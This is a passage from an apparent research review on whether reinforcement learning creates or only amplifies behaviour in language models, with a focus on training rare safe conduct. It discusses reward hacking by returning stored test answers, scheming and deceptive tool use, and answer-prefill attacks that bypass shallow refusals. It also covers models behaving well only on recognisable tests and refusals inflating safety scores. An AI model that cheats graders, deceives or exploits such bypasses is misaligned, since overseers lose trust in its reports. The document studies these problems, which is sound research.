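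A model that never produces a fact in 128 samples could still produce it up to 2.3% of the time, which is 23,000 times one in a million. On SimpleQA, where the original models were right only about 4% to 5% of the time, training brought no meaningful improvement. Training also brought little improvement on Natural Questions when the grader required an exact match. Llama gained only two points under that grading, compared with 16 when another language model judged whether its answer had the same meaning as the correct one.

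### Tool use and early training

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) make the clearest claim that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must find the director's name before it can search for that person. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't make up for the missing second search by making more attempts.

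One copy of the original model was trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and another by SFT on expert solutions to the same 200 questions. On 100 test questions of this two-stage type, with 64 attempts and up to five rounds of searching, the reinforcement learning model solved 81%, the original 77% and the SFT model 73%. With a single attempt, the original solved 36.3% and the reinforcement learning model 33.5%. The reinforcement learning model's advantage over the original appeared only with more attempts, the opposite of what happened in mathematics.

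The result rests on very few questions. Reinforcement learning gained five and lost one, and a split this uneven would occur about 22% of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way. The comparison with SFT is stronger. Of the ten questions that only one of the two methods solved, reinforcement learning solved nine, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

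Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a reweighting of strategies the original model already used. The trained agent's searches were likely under the original model, while its reasoning about the results was less likely. SFT reduced the variety of searches. In 64 attempts at a question, the original model tried about 40 different search sequences on average, the reinforcement learning model 46, and the SFT model 15.

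SFT doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large mathematics dataset, SFT maintained or increased the number of problems the model solved within 256 attempts on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. The variety of the demonstrations may explain part of the difference.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that an earlier SFT stage makes reinforcement learning look like mere sharpening. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from throughout that training. At the checkpoint taken after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school problems from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from early checkpoints failed. Pass@32 rose too. When SFT came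 first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

This can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues also trained their mathematics models directly from base models and still found crossing curves. They allowed far more than 32 attempts, and a problem unsolved in 32 attempts may still have a success rate of almost 9%. An early checkpoint also leaves more room for improvement. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning was less effective until Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining. The added text increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did.

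### Adding examples at the edge of ability

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger expansion, but its method uses solutions written by a teacher. The method samples 256 answers to each problem and sorts the problems by how many attempts the model needs. In each of three rounds, the teacher writes solutions to about 20 problems. The model can solve half of these only after dozens of attempts and can't solve the rest within 256. It trains briefly on the teacher's solutions with SFT, then undergoes ordinary reinforcement learning on problems chosen to suit its current ability.

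Across five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because a teacher supplied some of the solutions, the result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve. It does suggest that a few dozen well-chosen examples can give the later training something to reinforce.

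A developer can also reward the best of several answers, which gives an unusual correct answer more weight when the others fail. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., 2026) reduces the noise in the updates of one such method. Average pass@256 was 5.2% higher than with the earlier method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% higher on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This approach may preserve unusual solutions that already turn up in the samples.

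### Combining skills the model already has

Qu proposes reconciling these findings by asking what the model can do before training. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them common, as in the studies with crossing curves. If it can perform each step but almost never combines them, training may teach it to do so. If it can't perform a necessary step, it probably needs other training first.

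Learning a combination can look like both sharpening and expansion. Suppose training on other tasks raises the chance of each step in the four-step report from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2. The rate of complete reports then rises from about 1 in a million to 1 in 16. This looks like sharpening because each step was already fairly common, and like expansion because few laboratories would have seen the full sequence before training.

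Qu cites experiments in which Yuan and colleagues taught models two operations separately, but not how to combine them. The models then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning, and the skill transferred to new settings.

Qu's experiments show when this fails. Three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Each model performed both almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems that required two to four operations in sequence, even with 64 attempts per problem.

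After 150 updates of reinforcement learning, the two Qwen models still solved no problems, but Gemma-3-1B solved 48% on the first attempt. Gemma could start learning because it already had a few successes to learn from. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training, although it had solved none of the test problems. Developers checking whether a rare behaviour is reachable should therefore sample from the training tasks.

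After training on only 100 demonstrations of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% of the test problems on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.2%. The share solved at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) also rose, from 18.0% to 48.2%, so after reinforcement learning the model could solve some problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts.

However, testing skills separately can be misleading. Some models that had practised the second operation only within combinations scored almost zero on that operation alone, but still learned to solve 17% to 40% of the combined problems. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show whether measuring the separate skills improves on predictions made by counting complete solutions. The idea explains the conflicting results well, but a developer can't yet rely on it to predict how a training run will turn out.

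### Why small models don't set the limit

Most of these experiments used open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 72 billion. Failures in these experiments don't establish a limit on what frontier systems can learn, since those systems have larger base models and far more training. A stronger base model is likely to have more of the necessary skills and to combine them more often, so the same algorithm has more successes to learn from.

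Recent AI results in mathematics make it hard to defend a strict limit on what reinforcement learning can add. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing conjecture about how well computers can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. OpenAI released the proof that month, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

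The proof shows that a model can do more than repeat complete solutions from its pretraining data, but not how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning rather than from pretraining, demonstrations or extensive search after training. Even a new construction may combine familiar techniques.

Among the open models, evidence on whether size affects the gains is mixed. Yang and colleagues found gains of roughly 13 to 17 points on Natural Questions in Qwen2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. Bansal and colleagues' larger model started from a higher level but likewise didn't gain more from reinforcement learning.

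### From correct answers to safe conduct

Pass@k counts a problem as solved after one success, which suits a mathematical proof but not an agent's conduct. An agent that reports a faulty test once in 1,024 attempts can do it, but not reliably. Developers want a high pass@1 for honest reports and a low pass@k for cheating, even when k is large. Sharpening is therefore less disappointing for safety than for mathematics. Raising honest reports from 12% to 96%, as ProRL did for correct graph colourings, would be a major improvement even if it added no new behaviour.

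Training can just as easily sharpen the wrong behaviour. The models Wu and colleagues tested lost correct solutions even though their training rewarded correct answers. A grader that counts only passed tests gives no reward for honest reports, so they have even less protection.

The largest difference is how reliably responses can be checked. A program can compare a number with the right answer and almost never make a mistake, whereas a grader of conduct may have to judge whether an agent understood the fault and was right to stop. Grading errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose accurate reports occur once in a million attempts and the grader wrongly accepts one in 10,000 other responses. About 99% of the responses it rewards will then be ones it should have rejected, and training will mostly reinforce those.

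For the faulty test, developers can avoid much of this problem by planting the fault themselves. If they change one expected value in a sound test, a program can check whether the agent named that test, gave the correct value and left the file alone. Vaguer duties, such as asking permission before a risky action, are harder to check this way because people may disagree about when the agent should have asked.

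Rare safe behaviour may be more like the factual recall that Yang and colleagues studied than like finding a hard proof. A model that can find a wrong expected value and write a clear bug report has the necessary skills but lacks the tendency to use them. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that rewarding a few rare examples could make such behaviour more common in new situations too, if the examples appear in training and the grader recognizes them.

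## How rare is safe behaviour, and what has training achieved?

One in a million is a convenient assumption about how often a base model reports a faulty test. That rate would be far too low for refusing harmful requests, because base models often refuse them without being trained to. Other kinds of safe behaviour have few examples in human writing, so their starting rates may be much lower.

### Refusals before safety training

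In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% and their chat versions refused 90%.

The 48% is a share of prompts, not a sampling probability. The models always chose the most likely next token, and a program counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a common refusal phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". A model that complied with a request under this procedure might still refuse it in some random samples. If 48% were the sampling rate on every prompt, raising it to 90% would require a KL divergence of only 0.4 nats, compared with 12.1 nats from a starting rate of one in a million. At β = 0.1, the increase from 48% would require the reward for refusals to be only 0.23 higher than for other answers.

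Kissane and colleagues also examined how the models produce refusals. A network represents text as lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages a refusal direction. Adding this direction to the base models' activations made the models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it from the Qwen and Gemma base models almost eliminated their refusals. Directions computed from the chat models also worked in these base models, which suggests that chat training strengthened a mechanism the models had learned in pretraining. The evidence for LLaMA 1 is weaker, because its base model continued to refuse after the same removal.

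The prompt can matter as much as the model. In another test, described in the comments on the article, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant. The base rate of safe behaviour therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and a developer who measures it with an unsuitable prompt could greatly underestimate how often the model would behave safely with a better one.

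Many of the refusals from Pythia and LLaMA 1 were what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. One commenter suggests that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are very common on the internet. Such answers are harmless, but they are weak evidence that the model tends to decline requests because they are harmful.

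### Chatbot text in pretraining data

Base models released after ChatGPT may have learned to refuse from chatbot conversations that people posted online. But LLaMA 1, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the requests, so chatbot text isn't necessary for refusals. Its refusals were short and blunt, while Qwen and Gemma often refused in the style of a chat model. Kissane and colleagues suspect that leaked chatbot text explains this difference, but they could not establish it because LLaMA 1 is also less capable.

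Some developers deliberately include model-written text. Commenters on the article quote the Qwen2 technical report, which describes using Qwen models to write pretraining data and adding instruction-following examples to the mixture. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining text, which could also make refusals more common because the remaining text contains fewer examples of complying with harmful requests.

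These practices weaken the argument that safe behaviour must be rare because people seldom write it. If a safety-trained chatbot often shows a behaviour and its conversations enter the next base model's pretraining data, that model may show it fairly often too. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of that data chatbots wrote. The exponential tilt depends on the probability the reference model gives a behaviour, not on where the behaviour came from.

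### Can a few examples be enough?

Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in an earlier study, LIMA. The hypothesis is that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use when answering people. The researchers compared the next-token probabilities of base models with those of their fine-tuned versions and concluded that the differences supported the hypothesis.

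"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" introduces URIAL, a method for getting similar behaviour without changing any weights. URIAL places general instructions and a few carefully written example answers before the user's question. The paper describes its performance as surprisingly strong.

In principle, a few examples can make a very rare behaviour common. If each example multiplied the odds of an honest report by ten, eight examples would raise its probability from one in a million to 99%. But URIAL's examples mostly demonstrate a style of answering, so its success doesn't show that examples would have such a large effect on behaviour a base model almost never produces. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects more broadly that earlier studies showed simple methods can align a model to a certain degree, but didn't measure how much of the change from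 ordinary fine-tuning is superficial.

More recent work at Google DeepMind suggests that demonstrations can transfer much more than format. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that SFT causes many safety-relevant properties. The paper studies traits of a version of Gemini trained only with SFT, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Filtering out demonstrations with undesirable properties often worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, while deleting the prompts did not. A model can evidently learn behaviour from demonstrations even when a filter or a person would not notice that behaviour in them.

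### Changes in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. They argued that it should change later tokens too.

The KL divergence of a whole response is a sum of one term per token:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₜ E[KL(π(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | y₁…yₜ₋₁))]

Each term compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, given the text so far, and E averages over text written by the new model. Suppose a base model opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't" in 1% of its answers to a dangerous request, and always completes the refusal after that opening. Raising the rate of that opening to 99% adds 4.5 nats to the penalty. The later tokens add nothing, because the base model already continues a refusal correctly and training need not change them.

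A model trained this way is easy to attack. If a user can supply the first words of the answer, such as "Sure, here is how", the model continues with the same probabilities as the base model.

Informal evidence suggests that the reluctance of newer models extends beyond the opening of a response. A commenter on Kissane and colleagues' article, who tests models for dangerous capabilities, reports that answers obtained by getting around a refusal are usually weaker than those obtained by fine-tuning. The gap was largest for extreme harms and much smaller for ordinary crimes. This is one person's experience, without published measurements.

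An honest report of a faulty test usually comes late in a task, after the agent has run its code and investigated the failure. Training that changes only the agent's opening tokens would help if those tokens committed it to a plan that included reporting the fault. Otherwise, training has to change what the agent does when it discovers the fault, though this may also require changing only a few tokens.

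### Behaviour with few human models

People often decline requests, apologize and give warnings in writing, so a base model has many examples to learn from. Three other kinds of safe behaviour have fewer close equivalents:

- **Accepting shutdown.** No human author has been a computer program facing shutdown. People do write about stopping work when told to, which is similar in some ways, but online text also depicts people losing control of malicious AI agents, as OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out.
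- **Reporting one's own cheating.** Confessions exist, but people who cheat usually have reasons to keep quiet.
- **Stating one's own uncertainty accurately.** Phrases such as "I'm not sure" are very common. However, they describe what the human author knew, and a model that copies them at the usual rate won't necessarily be unsure about the right things.

Reporting someone else's faulty test is probably one of the more common behaviours, because programmers often write bug reports, many of them about tests with a wrong expected value. Such a report is unusual for an agent because the agent must give up on a task it could appear to complete. The one-in-a-million assumption may therefore be too pessimistic for this example, but more reasonable for an agent that has already cheated and should admit it.

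Refusal has a measured base rate, at least for the small models described above. The recent scores for corrigibility and honesty aren't base rates, because they come from models at the end of reinforcement learning. Before concluding that a behaviour is rare in a base model, a laboratory would have to draw many samples from it. Given the result with Pythia, the laboratory would also have to try several ways of presenting the situation.

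### OpenAI's beneficial-trait experiment

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported a large test of whether reinforcement learning can improve several of these behaviours together. Their paper, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, defines 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility. They define a corrigible model as one that remains steerable, accepts correction or shutdown and preserves human oversight.

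A language model wrote realistic conversations to test each trait in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for grading the answer. In one example, a user wants new firmware on hundreds of warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet, describes how to reverse the change and states the remaining risk.

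The researchers trained one model on a mixture of 5% data targeting the traits and 95% ordinary reinforcement learning data. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on ordinary data. On new conversations covering seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 on average and the trait-trained model scored 0.607.

| Trait | Baseline | Trait-trained model | Difference |
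|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.371 | 0.542 | 0.171 |
| Making its reasoning and uncertainty visible | 0.323 | 0.467 | 0.144 |
| Corrigibility | 0.264 | 0.468 | 0.204 |
| Planning for possible harm | 0.372 | 0.576 | 0.204 |
| Protecting people with less power | 0.499 | 0.724 | 0.225 |
| Resisting decisions based on status | 0.515 | 0.752 | 0.237 |
| Applying the same standards to everyone | 0.532 | 0.764 | 0.232 |

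Both columns come from the end of training, so the differences are between two ways of training a model and don't show how far either moved from its starting point. Corrigibility and visible reasoning had the lowest baseline scores, which fits the idea that behaviour with few human examples starts out rarer, but the criteria for these traits may also be harder to meet. Even after training, the corrigibility score was below one half, and it combines accepting shutdown with easier behaviour such as asking what the user intends.

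The model also scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations that the training didn't target, which covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and other subjects. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The model did significantly worse on three evaluations. The paper doesn't identify them, which makes it hard to judge whether the average conceals a serious loss. Some of the 53 evaluations are OpenAI's own, so outsiders can't repeat the full comparison.

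### Training on health alone

A narrower run gives stronger evidence that the effect spreads. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of the ordinary data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour, and tested the model on subjects other than health. It did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, and the average improvement across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points. Fourteen improvements and one decline were statistically significant.

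One of the 19 evaluations, similar to the faulty-test example, gives the model impossible coding tasks and measures whether it avoids cheating. The baseline scored 0.136 and the health-trained model scored 0.400, although none of the added data was about programming. The result is encouraging, but the score doesn't show how many agents reported the fault.

A separate, less favourable measurement in the same paper shows almost no improvement on impossible coding tasks. The baseline misbehaved in 49.7% of cases and the model trained on all the traits in 47.3%. The size of the improvement on these tasks therefore seems to depend on how the researchers measured it. In the same set of tests, misbehaviour fell more on a test for scheming, from 68.0% to 39.4%, and on one for deceptive tool use, from 91.3% to 67.8%.

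To check whether the conversations themselves caused the improvement, the researchers trained a model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore required the reward for good conduct, not just exposure to difficult situations.

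### How much of the gain is refusal?

A model can score well on some safety tests by refusing to answer. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two models only on prompts that neither had refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. It scored 0.483 on corrigibility, against 0.281 for the baseline, so refusals explain very little of that gain.

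Refusals may explain much more of the gain on deception. Among answers that were not refusals, the score for avoiding scheming rose only from 0.549 to 0.551, and the score for avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning fell from 0.613 to 0.610. These are among the behaviours where improvement would matter most, but the training seems mainly to have made the model refuse more often. Refusing can be the right response to a dangerous request, but it doesn't help an agent that should finish the honest part of a task and report the rest.

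The model might also have learned to recognize tests and behave better in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which makes them harder to recognize as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain was only 3.6 percentage points. The whole improvement is therefore unlikely to come from recognizing tests, though the improvement in real use may be closer to 4 points than to 9.

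### Does the improvement last?

The trait-trained model resisted hostile instructions better than the baseline, which is some evidence that the training changed more than a few opening phrases. When Jagadeesh and colleagues prompted the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice, so the trait-trained model hadn't become insensitive to instructions in general. These prompts came before the conversation and don't test the attack in which a user supplies the first words of the answer.

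Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.36 in a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in the trait-trained model. The comparison can't separate the effect of the traits from the effect of reinforcement learning in general, because the first model had received neither. The researchers acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary.

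### The December 2026 replication

OpenAI has not published the details of its training data and environments. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce the main results with open models and their own synthetic data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 updates with GRPO, using 32 prompts per update and 16 responses per prompt. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

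The main results held for this model. It improved on trait conversations from areas outside the training data and on other alignment tests, and it became more resistant to prompts that told it to behave badly. The results were much weaker on the other models tested, which included Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small.

Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough to improve these models, or that the newer models may have had less room for improvement. The difference matters for safety because a model that already behaves well has little need for the training, whereas one that behaves badly and still doesn't improve would be evidence that the method depends heavily on good data. Testing models with low starting scores would help distinguish between the two explanations. The replication makes it less likely that OpenAI's result depends on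 something peculiar to its private setup, but it gives little reason to expect the same gains from every model.

### Eliciting or creating?

The beneficial-trait results look much more like eliciting existing behaviour than creating new behaviour. If a score of 0.264 for corrigibility meant that 26.4% of answers were fully corrigible, 99% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one for training to reinforce. The grading criteria also allow partial credit, so answers can earn different rewards even when none gets full credit. On the prompts that neither model refused, the baseline's lowest score was 0.050, for avoiding deceptive tool use. If that were a success rate, 64 attempts would produce at least one success 96% of the time.

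The replication's sample size supports the same conclusion. Its 100 updates used at most 51,200 responses, so a one-in-a-million behaviour would have had only a 5% chance of appearing even once. Traits that improved in such a short run must have been fairly common at the start, or closely related to behaviour that was.

According to Jagadeesh and colleagues' summary of the work, OpenAI's model also was not first trained on synthetic documents meant to elicit the behaviour. The good behaviour that reinforcement learning amplified therefore came from the model's earlier ordinary training. They write that reinforcement learning lets models discover new behaviours that go beyond imitation. This may be true in general, but their experiments don't demonstrate it for safe behaviour.

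The spread from health to coding is more relevant to rare behaviour, because training improved conduct it never directly rewarded. But the improvement was modest compared with what very rare behaviour would need. If the scores are success rates, the rise from 0.136 to 0.400 multiplied the odds of avoiding a cheat by about 4.2. The same factor would turn a one-in-a-million behaviour into a roughly four-in-a-million one. Several rounds of such training could raise the odds further if each round had a similar effect, but that would need testing.

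Average scores can also hide new behaviour on particular prompts. A corrigibility score of 0.264 could come from good conduct in a quarter of the conversations and almost none in the rest. Training could then have created good conduct in some of the difficult conversations and only made it more frequent in the others. OpenAI could check this by sampling several thousand of the starting model's answers to each conversation where it did worst, and comparing them with the trained model's answers.

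## When safe and unsafe strategies earn the same reward

A grader scores only part of what a model does. Suppose the coding agent now faces sound tests. It can pass them by writing a correct program, or by writing one that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. If the grader counts only passed tests, both strategies earn full marks. Reinforcement learning will make passing common, but the reward does not favor either strategy. The model's habits before training then have much more influence on which one it uses.

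### Equal rewards preserve the reference odds

Take two responses, a and b, and divide the probability that the exponential tilt gives one by the probability it gives the other. The normalizing constant Z cancels, which leaves

ln[π\*(a)/π\*(b)] = ln[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and β drops out, so the two responses keep the odds they had under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that weakening the penalty can't raise the odds of a rare response relative to a common one with the same reward. The same holds for the reversed KL penalty, because its optimum also multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward.

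Suppose the reference model writes a correct program in 1% of attempts, cheats by returning stored answers in 9%, and fails in the other 90%. With a reward of 1 for passing and β = 0.1, the optimal policy passes 99.96% of the time. It writes correct programs in about 10% of attempts and returns stored answers in about 90%. Correct programs become ten times as common, but stored answers still outnumber them nine to one, as they did in the reference model.

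A small difference in reward would change this. A bonus of β · ln 9 for correct programs, as in GX-Chen and colleagues' training method, would make the two strategies equally common. Making 99% of the passing programs correct would take a reward gap of β · ln(9 × 99), which is 0.68 at β = 0.1 and 0.068 at β = 0.01. At the lower β, a developer could produce that gap by inspecting programs at random, catching 7% of the stored answers and scoring them zero.

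Inspection only helps when the strategies differ visibly, though. Two agents might write the same correct program, one because it follows the specification and the other because it expects the grader to run extra tests. Any score based on the program would be the same for both agents.

### Policy gradient widens an early lead

Without a penalty, ordinary policy gradient training doesn't even preserve the odds. The log of the ratio between two softmax probabilities is the difference between the options' scores. Since each score changes at a rate equal to the option's probability p times its advantage A, the log-ratio changes at the rate

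d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁ · A₁ − p₂ · A₂

Two options with the same reward have the same advantage, A, so the right-hand side becomes (p₁ − p₂) · A. If both earn the highest reward, A is positive as long as the model still sometimes chooses an option with a lower reward, and the more common option's lead over the other grows.

The research group Geodesic gives a short proof that the leading option never loses its lead. The ratio would have to fall back to 1 for that to happen, but it rises whenever the leader is ahead.

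The effect can be large. The table compares the two kinds of training at the point where failures have fallen to 1% of attempts.

| | Before training | Exponential tilt | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 9% | 89.1% | 98.6% |
| Correct programs | 1% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| Failures | 90% | 1% | 1% |

Policy gradient training raises the ratio of cheats to honest successes from 9 to about 238. Honest work becomes rarer than it was at the start, even though it earns full reward. If the starting rates were swapped, the same process would nearly eliminate cheating.

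The idealized update from the discussion of training at β = 0 leaves the ratio of safe to unsafe strategies unchanged. The policy gradient, however, weights updates by how often each strategy occurs, so a strategy that starts out modestly more common comes to be used almost exclusively. The same weighting slows the learning of rare behaviour.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the same equation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* and call the collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable. They regard a KL penalty as only opposing the collapse. This understates the penalty's effect, because at the optimum of the penalized objective, the odds between equally rewarded strategies exactly match those of the reference model. A training run that stops early may still be far from that optimum.

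Their remedy is to divide each reward by the estimated probability of the outcome, so that an outcome no longer becomes more likely just because it is already common. The policy then tends towards giving each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO concentrated on one region while the modified version covered all four. For the coding agent, this would make half of the successes correct programs and half stored answers. But the algorithm would have to count these as different outcomes, and a developer who can tell them apart can just give the stored answers a lower score.

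Chance also affects the mix of strategies a model learns. Geodesic simulated training on small samples, starting with equal probabilities for the two best options. Different runs ended with different mixtures because whichever option happened to appear more often in the first few batches gained a lead. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced this variation. Two runs from the same checkpoint could therefore earn equal scores but behave differently, and a developer who examined only one would miss the difference.

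### When cheating pays slightly more

Geodesic also considers a case in which honest work earns less reward than cheating. An agent can solve 80% of its tasks honestly, so honest work earns an average reward of 0.8. Cheating always earns 1, and a third option earns nothing. Training moves towards cheating if honest work and cheating start out equally common, but the agent learns honest work first if cheating starts out rare enough.

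This order doesn't last, because with exact gradients the toy model always converges to the highest reward eventually. A good starting point only delays the cheating, though the delay can be long, because a cheat earns only 0.2 more once the agent nearly always works honestly. By the earlier formula for learning time, cheating would take about 5,000 units to rise from one attempt in a thousand to one in two, and about five million to rise from one in a million. With small samples, even a start that looked safe under exact gradients sometimes led to cheating, because a few early cheats were enough to trigger it.

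A KL penalty can make the advantage permanent. Suppose the agent chooses one strategy for all its tasks, and cheating is a thousandth as common as honest work under the reference model. If cheating earns 0.2 more reward, a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of cheating by 7.4, which keeps cheating below 1%. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 485 million, so the agent almost always cheats.

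An agent that can tell which tasks are too hard to solve honestly would cheat mainly on those. On the tasks it can solve honestly, both strategies earn 1 and cheating stays at a thousandth of the honest rate. On the others, honest work earns 0 while cheating still earns 1, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy cheats 96% of the time. The average reward gap of 0.2 combines a gap of 0 on the solvable tasks with a gap of 1 on the tasks where an honest agent would have to admit failure.

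Geodesic states that these toy models don't prove that language models learn this way. A network has no separate score for each strategy, and an update to one can change the others. The calculations are most useful for showing that a developer would have to measure how often each strategy appears before reinforcement learning begins and on which tasks the strategies' rewards differ.

### Choosing between two policies in one model

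Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a language model in which this kind of selection is easy to see. They started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct and a set of simple multiple-choice science questions. Each question was labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", but the questions were identical under both labels.

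They then wrote answers for two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each answer opens by naming the character. After supervised training on 1,500 of these answers, half from each character, the model opened as each character about half the time. When the researchers supplied the opening "I am Alice" or "I am Bob", the model followed that character's pattern. The trained model was therefore approximately a mixture of the two characters' policies.

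The next stage used reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all labelled A. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The model learned to open as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on those labelled B fell from 0.40 to 0, because Alice refuses them.

The fall can't reflect lost knowledge of the subject, since the model was answering the same questions under the other label. The final accuracy of 0.63 is also close to the 0.651 that the original Gemma model scored before this training. When Barzdukas and colleagues trained on label B instead, the model settled on Bob and stopped answering questions labelled A. In each case, training changed which policy the model used but left most of its ability to answer intact.

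Accuracy should double when the share of Alice answers doubles, but it rose by only about half. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the shortfall to always taking the most likely next token when they measured accuracy, which exaggerated small imbalances in the original mixture. In preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, accuracy did double, from 0.30 to 0.60.

The pattern also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in a version where two different sets of questions replaced the labels. In another version, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. A model built with six labels learned to refuse the three it was not trained on. Another model had labels for the years 2024 to 2027, and after training on tasks from one year, it performed badly on tasks from later years.

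Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that all of these models are artificial. The two policies were deliberately added through supervised training, with names that made them easy to count. The experiments show that a reward can select a whole pattern of behaviour, including parts that never affect the score, but they don't show how often ordinary pretraining produces such clearly separated patterns.

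Alice won because she earned more on the training label. If two policies earn the same reward in training and behave differently only outside it, the starting mixture matters more. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in a mixture of fixed policies with trainable weights, policies that earn less than the highest average reward disappear, and any lead among the policies tied for the highest keeps growing. Geodesic simulated a case with three patterns of thinking: one that usually fails, one that does the task for the intended reasons, and one that behaves the same as the second in training but badly in new situations. Runs with different starting mixtures had indistinguishable training curves, but only the run in which the intended pattern began with a lead behaved well outside training.

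An agent that should report faulty tests could therefore report every one in marked coding exercises and none anywhere else. Evaluating the agent on unmarked tasks would reveal the problem, but more training on marked ones wouldn't fix it.

### Traits that spread along with success

The reward a strategy earns is an average over the training tasks, so two strategies that look equally good on one task can differ overall. This is how a trait that no grader mentions can spread. Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation to calculate the change in a trait's average level after one update:

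change in trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the response's new probability divided by its old one. So a trait can spread without helping to earn the reward, which the paper calls trait hitchhiking. The equation is exact for traits that can be judged from a response's text. Traits defined by a model's internal activations need a second term, because the same text can produce different activations after the update.

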